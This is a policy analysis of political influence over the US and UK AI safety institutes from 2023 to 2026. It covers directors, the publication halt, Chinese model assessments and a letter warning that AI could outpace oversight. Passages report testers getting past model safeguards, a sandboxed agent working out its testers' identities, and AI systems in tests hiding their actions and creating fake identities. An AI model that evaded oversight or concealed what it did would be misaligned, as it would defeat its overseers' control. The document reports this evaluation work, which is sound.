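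The FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, was a doctor, and many of his staff praised his knowledge of the science. Goldman and colleagues concluded that scientists' views of integrity depended partly on whether they thought their leaders were competent and trustworthy. But the agencies also did different work. The EPA regulated pollution and studied climate change, where the administration disagreed strongly with many scientists. An appointee with Gottlieb's qualifications might have had a much harder time at the EPA.

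Pressure can also come from above an agency's head. At the CDC, 31% of respondents named the White House as one of the greatest barriers to science-based decisions, while 21% named political appointees. Choosing the CDC's director differently would not necessarily have reduced pressure from the White House. Scientists' own politics may also affect their answers, since people who dislike a president are probably quicker to see interference in his appointees' orders.

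A better test, which none of these surveys used, would put the same questions to the same staff before and after a change in the appointment rules and compare their answers with those of staff at a similar body whose rules stayed the same.

### Staff at AI safety institutes

We found no survey of staff at any AI safety institute. The 2018 American survey didn't include NIST, the US centre's parent agency, and took place years before the centre existed. Most of what outsiders know about pressure on the centre's staff comes from a few former officials.

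A small institute could solve much of the non-response problem by persuading nearly everyone to answer. Suppose 160 of UK AISI's roughly 200 staff answered, and 16 said that someone outside their research team had told them to drop a test or change a conclusion. The true share of staff would be between 8% and 28%, depending on the 40 who didn't answer, a far narrower range than in any of the American or Canadian surveys.

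Anonymity would be harder to protect. If the institute published results for a team of eight people, its director might easily guess who had complained, and staff who foresaw this would answer less honestly. An outside body could run the survey and publish only the totals for the whole institute. That body should also ask who made each request and why, since some requests may have a good security reason.

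## The United States case, 2023 to 2026

No staff survey is available, so the history of the US centre has to draw on official statements, the centre's own publications and press reports, many of which rely on unnamed officials. These sources mostly agree on what happened to the centre but often disagree on why.

### The first director and the change of government

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction. Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became its first director in February 2024. That April, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose five more senior staff. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, she called them "the best in their fields". One was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who became head of AI safety.

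Political control of the institute's leadership therefore began under Biden, before Donald Trump returned to office. A cabinet secretary chose a director who knew the White House and placed specialists beneath her. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and joined UK AISI in testing a model from each company before its release. It published the results of both tests in late 2024.

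Trump returned to office in January 2025 and on his first day revoked the Biden order behind much of the institute's work. Kelly left the next month. It is unclear who ran the institute day to day for the following fourteen months. In March 2026 its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, was listed to introduce its work in a NIST presentation, which suggests it had no permanent director. NIST had only an acting director, Craig Burkhardt, for part of this time.

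The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and gave it a new mission in June 2025. In the Department of Commerce announcement, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He made the renamed centre the AI industry's main government contact for testing. A year later, officials reportedly cited national security as a reason to stop the centre from publishing.

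In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also told the centre to study leading Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions, and to publish the results where appropriate.

### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he lost the post within days.

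According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The government was in a legal fight with the company, which had told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security".

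The Commerce Department described the change more blandly. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. In this account, Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose somebody else. The site first wrote that Burns would leave the centre, but later corrected the story.

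The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job and on who decided that he shouldn't have it. The department gave no reason for the decision. Burns's LinkedIn profile showed that he had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, so the people who hired him presumably knew. If so, the objection probably came from someone above them, which fits the Post's account.

A reasonable objection to Burns was that he would have had to judge the models of a company he had just left, as well as those of its competitors. But governments usually deal with such conflicts by making an official sell any shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer. The department also didn't cite a conflict of interest in its statement to the Daily Signal.

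The episode may also affect who applies next, because a candidate from any AI company must now consider whether the president might fall out with her former employer.

### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and briefly been acting head of ARPA-E, the energy research agency. He had also held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Immediately before his appointment he was senior adviser to the deputy commerce secretary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

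Fall was not a typical patronage appointment, because he had far more experience managing government research than Burns. Burns, however, had worked on the kind of models the centre tests. Fall was also better known to the people who appointed him, so they may have chosen him partly for his experience and partly because he was a familiar colleague.

On 20 July 2026, the department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. Axios reported, citing an unnamed Commerce official, that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary". In April, however, a department spokesman had announced Fall as "the next Director" without calling him interim. No public document from April shows whether the department planned a short stay without saying so or found a convenient explanation afterwards.

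Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while remaining director of NIST, a job he had started three weeks earlier. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". The post was still open when the Associated Press published *Staff at the US center for AI safety* on 8 November. In late November, eighteen weeks after Fall's exit, the centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed no director.

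In the studies of other American agencies, long vacancies were associated with poorer ratings. Raman differs somewhat from a typical stand-in because he has a settled post of his own and could stay in charge for years. But he also runs the rest of NIST, and a director who spends one day a week on the centre can't do much to defend its staff or recruit new ones.

### Closer to the White House

The centre took its present name after Trump signed an order in September 2026 telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications and on their websites. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon's AI office also changed its name. NASA staff complained of pressure from the agency's head to make the changes quickly, according to Dinner's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*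 (2026).

This renaming changed very little at the centre. Its official list of duties is almost word for word the one Lutnick issued in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Lutnick had used the first renaming to announce a new mission, while the second came from a government-wide order.

A change in reporting lines would matter more. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, in a story that Reuters summarised and CNA carried. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information also reported that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns lost the job. All of this comes from two unnamed officials, one at the White House and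 one at the Commerce Department.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre was reporting informally to a White House office. This arrangement may be part of the same plan. It would leave the centre formally inside NIST, but might give its staff two sets of superiors. If Raman wanted a report published and Cairncross didn't, it isn't clear whose decision would stand.

On 4 October the president had meanwhile announced another body with an interest in the centre's work, the Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's technology chief, the chairman of the consumer protection agency and the head of the federal personnel office. The force has no legal authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead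 his Super Intelligence Force*. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so the centre's place in the new structure remains uncertain.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and a Pentagon official showed a push to treat model safety as a matter for secrecy and presidential discretion. He feared this would overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The group also includes the consumer protection chairman, who could advocate for those subjects, but an intelligence chief leads it.

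### What the centre published

The table shows the centre's main publications alongside its changes of leader. It draws on NIST's list and the individual reports. Burns has no row because he held the post for only a few days, if at all.

| Period | Leader | Model assessments | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | One Anthropic and one OpenAI model, both with UK AISI | Draft guidance on misuse; work on the hijacking of AI agents |
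| February 2025 to April 2026 | Unclear | Several DeepSeek models | Guidance on statistics in testing and on monitoring released models; agreement to help test AI that federal agencies buy |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2 | Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| July to November 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Guidance on handling incidents during training and testing |

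Some dates near the leadership changes are approximate. The centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, when its leadership was changing, and the Kimi K3 assessment came out around the time Fall left.

The centre continued to publish without a permanent director, including some of its most careful technical guidance in the long gap before April 2026. The clearer change was in its subjects. The list includes two reports devoted to American models from the Biden administration and none from the Trump administration, when every model assessment concerned a Chinese developer. Those assessments included American models only for comparison.

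### When and why publication stopped

The Wall Street Journal first reported a halt on 10 June 2026, in a story the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed sources told the Journal that Cairncross and other officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out an executive order from the previous week. The centre continued its testing during this period.

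The reported reason was national security. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted testing to give more weight to security. That concern is reasonable because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals.

The same sources also described a dispute over who should control the work. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did. A national security memo from the same week named the security agencies in its section on AI threats, but not the centre. Officials may therefore have stopped the reports partly to protect secrets and partly to move the work to people they controlled, as either motive would have led to the same instruction.

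White House officials also told the centre to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. The instruction is hard to justify as a way to protect sensitive results, because the announcement was about plans for testing. It also did not keep the agreements out of public view, since CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reproduced the news and Microsoft described its side of the arrangement in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

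The halt was not complete. On 17 July the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (CAISI, 2026). The centre and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then published a study of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Officials may have lifted the June instruction for a few weeks, or it may never have covered Chinese models. The Commerce Department may also have published against the White House's wishes, but nothing in the public record supports that.

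NIST's public lists show no model assessments from the centre after July. The British-American study was still the centre's newest item in mid-August, and members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had disappeared. By mid-November the NIST list had one more item from the centre, guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI. It appeared under the centre's new name, so it must date from late September or later. The Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore accurate for model assessments but too broad if it covers guidance.

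Guidance is useful to a company that wants to improve its procedures, but a hospital can't use it to find out whether the model it is about to buy will help an intruder. Guidance also carries little political risk, because general advice about incidents can be given without naming the companies that had them.

### The tests of Chinese models

CAISI's full report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), gives enough detail to check how far the centre's researchers kept control of the methods.

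GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it independently of its developer. The centre ran it on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. To check its setup, the centre repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results. For mathematics it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, because leaving the prompt out lowered scores by 5% to 10% and would have made the model look worse.

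The centre also used tests it had never published. Developers train models on internet text, so a model may have seen the answers to a public test. On PortBench, a private test, a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language. The table compares GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on this test and two public ones. The last column is this report's own calculation, which treats the published margins as standard errors.

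| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private, software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 36.3 | 7.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| SMT 2025 (public, mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The standard error of the PortBench gap is √(4.5² + 2.6²), or about 5.2, so the gap of 36.3 is about 7 standard errors. A gap of less than 2 standard errors could easily be chance, so the two models are level in mathematics, but the PortBench gap is real. The gap on the private software test is six times the gap on the public one. This may be because GLM-5.2 saw some of the public problems in training, but the tests also measure different skills.

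To compare models overall, the centre used item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher. The centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as an American model released six months earlier, and about four months behind in cyberattack skills.

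Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude. The centre disputed this because the model did significantly worse than an even older version of Claude on the centre's private software test. But it also judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model in the world at its release, and found that none of the 31 publicly known methods of hijacking AI agents worked on it. These favourable findings suggest that the centre's aim was not simply to disparage Chinese technology.

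The weakest part of the method is the comparison of safeguards. The centre tested American models with the filters their makers add for the public, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service. It acknowledged that tests through that service might give different results. The comparison is therefore fair for assessing misuse by criminals, who can download the model without those filters, but could mislead a business that uses Z.ai's service.

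Some of the safeguard tests were also small. One used 30 malicious requests about hacking, so each answer moved the score by more than three percentage points. The biology test recorded whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct, so a detailed but useless reply would still count against the model.

There is much stronger evidence that politics influenced the centre's choice of subject than that it influenced the method. Lutnick told the centre to assess "adversary AI systems", and the White House asked for studies of Chinese models in particular. When the centre published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Lutnick used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. According to MeriTalk, the GLM-5.2 report came out while the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies, which it accused of training their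 models on the output of American ones.

The centre also has practical reasons to study these models. Americans already use them, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The centre needs no permission to test an open-weight model or publish the results. The leading American models are mostly closed, and the centre examines them under voluntary agreements that could restrict what it says.

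These reasons explain why Chinese models were convenient to assess, but not why the centre published no report devoted to an American one after 2024. American companies have also released open-weight models, and under Biden the institute published results on closed models with their developers' agreement. The centre could answer the charge of political selection by announcing a rule in advance, such as assessing every model that passes a certain score, whichever country it comes from. A minister would then have to override the rule openly to protect a favoured company.

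### The case for closeness to the president

A small civilian unit several layers down in the Commerce Department can find a serious danger and fail to get anyone's attention. The memo that left the centre out of the government's plans for AI threats suggests this risk was real. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to AI policymakers. If the centre found that a new model could break into a power station, someone in the president's office could call the energy department and the company the same afternoon.

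The centre had gained no extra money from closeness by November 2026. NIST requested the increase for 2027 before the reported October move, so getting it would not show that closeness had helped. Congress makes the final decision on funding, and some members are already suspicious about the missing reports.

The centre's closeness to the president also depends on the people around him, who may not stay long. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two venture capitalists who first ran AI policy in Trump's second term, had both left those posts by November 2026. The centre could gain a powerful supporter at the White House and lose him within a year, by which time its links with the rest of NIST might have weakened.

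### The case that it threatens credibility

No published evidence shows that the White House has altered the centre's findings, but readers cannot see how officials handled the drafts. A favourable report on a model from a company close to the president would now convince fewer people, even if the tests were perfect.

A government in dispute with a developer could also use test results to punish it. Anthropic had relied on a civilian agency to examine its models since the Biden years and was then fighting the administration in court. Because the agreements are voluntary, a company in that position could share less with the testers if it believed officials would use the centre's findings against it.

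OpenAI nevertheless called in June for the government to strengthen the centre. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's sophisticated testing and its relationships with leading companies. This support is evidence that developers found the work worthwhile, but OpenAI also has an interest in who does the testing. A company might well prefer a civilian tester it knows to a security agency that could delay its next product.

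Private evaluation firms are another source of reassurance for companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted these firms' work and can limit their access. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing would then play. One answer is that a public institute doesn't depend on a developer's fees. That advantage matters much less if the institute can't publish, or if people assume it publishes only what the White House likes.

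### What caused what

Appointments, budgets, secrecy and general policy all affected the centre, sometimes in the same month. The table gives the most likely cause of each change and the main reason to doubt it.

| Change | Likeliest cause | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal | Political control of the appointment | Only unnamed sources give the reason |
| No permanent director since July 2026 | Delay by the department that appoints one | Good candidates may have refused |
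| Concentration on Chinese models | Instructions from Lutnick and the White House | Open-weight models are easier to test and report on |
| Halt in model assessments | White House security policy | Rivalry between officials may have contributed |
| Low number of assessments | Small budget and staff | The centre may have tested many more models in private |
| "Super intelligence" in the name | Order to the whole government | None |

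The centre's budget can't explain the changes over time, because it was about $10 million a year under both presidents. The centre published results on American models on that budget in 2024 and could presumably have done so again. More money would have let it test more models, but wouldn't have made the White House allow publication.

The power to choose the director explains only part of what happened. Raimondo picked Kelly, and the institute under Kelly published reports on American companies. The June halt came during Fall's tenure, but it was reportedly ordered by White House officials whom Fall had not appointed and could not dismiss. Even if a panel of scientists had selected the centre's director, Cairncross could still have issued the same instruction.

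The director might have felt freer to object, ask for the order in writing or tell Congress about it if the president couldn't easily have removed him. Fall left about six weeks after the halt became public. Nobody has publicly connected the two events, and if his appointment really was temporary, there may be no connection. The House draft bill would give the director power over publication but wouldn't make the director harder to remove.

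If the centre resumes publishing assessments, its choice of what to publish could help show whether officials stopped publication for security or political reasons. If they wanted to keep dangerous details from criminals, the centre should be able to remove those details and publish short verdicts on both American and Chinese models. Security will be a poor explanation if the centre again publishes only on Chinese models, since a description of how to misuse a Chinese model that anyone can download is at least as helpful to a criminal as one about an American model.

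## The United Kingdom case, 2023 to 2026

UK AISI, like the US centre, has changed its name and leaders since 2023. It has also lost its parent department, but it still publishes tests of American models.

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. In June, Sunak and his technology secretary chose Ian Hogarth to chair it. Hogarth was a technology investor who had argued in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow the race to build superhuman AI. He reported directly to the two ministers and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built such models.

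The taskforce also had an advisory board. Its members included the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; Paul Christiano, who later joined the US centre; and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The board could advise but had no power to choose the taskforce's leader or decide its work.

Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had run the domestic side of Sunak's private office, became the taskforce's director. He and Hogarth kept their posts when Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. There is no public record of an open competition for either job, though departments often move serving officials like Ilott without one.

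According to the UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test models, do research and share information, but not regulate companies. Sunak had at least as much control over the first appointments as any American politician had at the US centre. He used it to appoint a chairman who was openly worried about AI, which shows that political appointment does not always favour people who play down a danger.

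### What the 2025 renaming changed

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he presented the name as a better description of work already under way. He said the staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

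DSIT gave the details the same day in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. DSIT said the institute would no longer cover bias and would not cover freedom of speech.

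The table compares the founding document with the aims ministers set in February 2025 and the research agenda the institute published that May.

| Topic | November 2023 | From February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Listed | Kept |
| Loss of human control over AI | Listed | Listed, with separate work on alignment and control | Grew |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse images | No separate heading | New team | Added |
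| Persuasion and psychological effects | Listed | Listed as human influence | Kept |
| Biased outputs and discrimination | Listed | Excluded | Vanished |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Excluded | None |

These lists don't show how many staff worked on each topic, but the institute's grants give some idea of its priorities. Its first grant programme, in 2024, offered up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from harms such as deepfakes. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with other governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic, as partners. The institute had shifted its funding towards the behaviour of models, although its new name might have suggested a narrower interest in criminals and hostile states.

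Kyle also raised that subject when he wrote to Parliament about the renaming. Citing a scientific report led by Bengio, he wrote that risks might come from the models as well as from people who misused them. So his claim that the work "won't change" was right about the most dangerous capabilities but wrong about bias.

Much of the measurement does not require deciding what counts as unfair, which a minister can reasonably argue is a job for an elected politician, not a laboratory. A researcher can give a model a thousand CVs that are identical except that half have a man's name and half a woman's, and count how many of each it recommends for interview. Parliament and the courts can then decide what to do about the difference. After February 2025 such measurement was no longer on the institute's agenda, although other British regulators still had duties on discrimination.

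Kyle spoke three days after a summit in Paris at which the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised excessive concern about AI safety. The exclusion of free speech, which the institute had never listed as a topic, may have been meant to reassure Washington. That is only an inference from the timing, and ministers did not give this reason.

British ministers gave broader instructions than American ones about whose models to test. In a statement of 24 February, republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister promised tests of models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Just over three months later, Lutnick's instructions to the US centre singled out the systems of rival countries.

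### New leaders and a new department

By early 2026 Ilott had left, and Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, was interim director. There is no public account of how the government chose him. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that he returned to GCHQ when a permanent director arrived. He therefore knew that his next job depended on an intelligence agency.

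In April 2026, while Beaumont was in charge, the AI Security Institute published its tests of the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model, although one might expect such a director to favour secrecy. That month it also described a problem in its own laboratory, which an institute worried mainly about appearances would probably have kept quiet. Its staff had put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, and taken steps to hide where it was, but the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators.

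DSIT advertised the permanent director's job in June 2026. In July, Andy Burnham became prime minister, abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The competition for the job finished after these changes, and Henry de Zoete became director in August.

De Zoete had founded Look After My Bills, a company that switched customers to cheaper energy deals, and, as Sunak's adviser on AI, had helped set up the institute. He was not an AI researcher, but the advertised job left the science to the chief research officer, so it suited him better than it would have suited most academics.

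The selection panel's shortlist and ranking are not public, so outsiders can't tell how strong the competition was or whether ministers had much influence on the job description. Party patronage is unlikely, because de Zoete had worked for Conservative ministers and a Labour government appointed him. But he was a political insider who knew what prime ministers want from an adviser. That knowledge helps a director get a hearing, and it may also make him quicker to sense which findings are unwelcome.

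The institute announced Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer at the same time. He had spent the previous decade in government departments, most recently DSIT. UKTN's report on the appointments did not cover how either man was selected.

The move to the Cabinet Office brought the institute closer to the prime minister but had little visible effect on its work. In late November, four months after Burnham abolished DSIT, the institute's website still described it as part of that department. Burnham made the more noticeable change above the institute, by giving the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table.

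### Jade Leung's two jobs

Jade Leung joined the institute from OpenAI and became its chief technology officer. She later also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, a personal appointment that prime ministers can make without an open competition.

In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. She would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a different body from Hogarth's, while holding a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The announcement described her new work as strategic advice and did not mention a competition or any formal powers.

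Leung's two earlier jobs gave the institute direct access to the prime minister, but they also created a possible conflict of interest, because she was helping to run tests of the AI industry's models while also helping to attract that industry. Narayan praised her for establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres.

No published evidence suggests that this overlap affected a test result, but the lack of separation between the duties would make it harder to reassure a sceptic. When Leung stepped back, the government said that it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister. Choosing someone from outside the institute would reduce both the conflict of interest and the institute's access to the prime minister.

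### The institute's output

The institute's most prominent peer-reviewed paper is the study of persuasion published in *Science*. Its staff also helped write AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it after peer review. The institute publishes much of its other work as reports and blog posts, which come out faster but without outside review.

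The broadest is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which brought together two years of tests. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* listed the main results:

- Models completed about 50% of apprentice-level cyberattack tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023, and one model completed an expert-level task for the first time.
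- They completed software tasks that take a person an hour more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% two years earlier.
- Testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, though it took them about 40 times as long with a newer generation of models. That is the difference between ten minutes and nearly seven hours.

The finding that all their safeguards fail must have been unwelcome to developers. But DSIT reported in its headline findings that protection varied without naming the company with the weakest safeguards. Those findings would have been little help to a customer trying to choose the safest model. The anonymity may have been a condition of access, or a courtesy to companies that were still fixing the faults.

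The institute did name the model in its Mythos evaluation. It found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model before it, according to ministers quoted in Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*. However, Anthropic had already announced that Mythos could find software flaws in every major operating system, and had kept it from general release. The institute confirmed what the company had claimed, which is weaker evidence of independence than reporting that a model was dangerous when its developer had called it safe.

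Eastern Eye reported in August 2026 that AI systems in the institute's tests had attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hidden their actions without being told to. Companies rarely advertise such behaviour, though some disclose it.

The institute's most widely used product may be Inspect, its free software for running tests on AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Their adoption of it is a good sign of quality because they are specialists who could write their own software. Shared software also makes it easier for one laboratory to repeat another's test, but a subtle error in Inspect would affect results at many laboratories.

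Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the Mythos evaluation, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The Trump administration was considering vetting AI models under rules that resembled the British approach, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

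Most of the praise comes from people with some stake in the institute or from sources close to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it "highly effective". They cite DSIT's annual report for the dozens of vulnerabilities the institute found, the institute's own blog for the adoption of its tools, and the Civil Service Commission, which had worked with the institute on recruitment, for its success in recruiting. The claims may all be true, but none is an outside judgement of the research. Peer reviewers have judged individual papers, but nobody appears to have published an independent review of the whole programme.

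A review would be fairly cheap. A few university specialists with security clearance could choose twenty confidential evaluations at random, repeat some of the tests and publish an overall verdict without the secret details. They could also compare the institute's predictions about each model with what happened after its release.

### Who lets the testers in

For three years developers mostly agreed to share their models with the institute, which gave British testers access that few governments had. In 2026, first developers and then the US government put this arrangement under strain.

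In early September, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, when Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about this in Parliament, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but might also help reduce them. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. Neither reply made clear whether the report was true.

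On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading American developers to hold new models back from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that Britain had regained its early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the gap between the two newspaper reports. The interruption may have been longer if the White House made its request before Politico learned of it.

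Even a temporary request of this kind can damage testing. If a company plans to release a model in four weeks and an American agency needs three of them, British testers would have one week left. They might still catch an obvious fault, but they would have to drop the slower attempts to get past the model's safeguards, and their report would look more reassuring because they had tested less.

There had been an earlier warning. Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* recounts that the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model, before Burnham took office, and that this alarmed AI specialists outside the United States.

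Independence from British ministers would not have prevented the September request. It might have made things worse, because an independent laboratory cannot raise the matter with the president as a prime minister can. The government has not published what it offered or argued to win the access back, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made promises about what the institute would publish on American models.

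The institute needs access to developers' next models, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism of their previous ones. It has reported enough faults to show that it does not simply side with the companies, but outsiders cannot know how many reports it softened or never wrote.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham on 29 November about AI systems that help build their successors, and the government published their four-page letter the next day. Their central judgement, which Burnham read to a committee of MPs, was that without a change of course AI might improve "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that they believed this but were "highly uncertain" about it.

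They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one without human involvement, and that system designs the next. They thought this had "come a lot closer in recent months". Their evidence, which the business magazine Inc. Russia described in detail, drew on the institute's three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups.

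In August 2026, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks at Anthropic, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of research work involved substantial use of AI. The company had not yet seen a new model developed without human involvement. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents whose daily output equalled almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

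De Zoete and Burnikell argued that partial automation is dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. A mistake that those systems miss can then affect the next model. If a team can properly check 100 experiments a week and its AI agents start to run 1,000, the team can check only a tenth of them, and may not know which ones are important to check.

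They also pointed out that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments could learn about a new capability very late. According to Politico's account, relayed in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, they warned that clear signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

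They acknowledged several reasons for doubt. Progress could slow because computing power or new training data runs short, or because models have difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures also came from the developers' own assessments. A company might exaggerate how much its models contribute to research because this impresses investors, or say a model did "most of the work" on a task when a person supplied the only good idea.

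The institute has better evidence of its own on cyberattacks. It had found that the length of task an AI system could complete alone was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026. If a model can manage a one-hour task, its successor a year later can manage nearly three hours at the earlier rate and more than five at the later one. This supports the claim that capabilities are growing faster, but doesn't directly support the claim that AI systems will soon improve themselves.

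The letter contrasts sharply with the government's tone in February 2025, when Kyle said at Munich that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Officials serving ministers committed to AI-led growth had now told the prime minister that nobody could show how to control the next systems, which is good evidence that they could deliver bad news in private.

The letter is weaker evidence that the institute could publish bad news against a minister's wishes, because Burnham asked for it to be published, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He used it to launch his own plans, announcing a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair and saying he would seek an international agreement when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. No published rule would have forced him to release the letter if he had preferred to keep it private.

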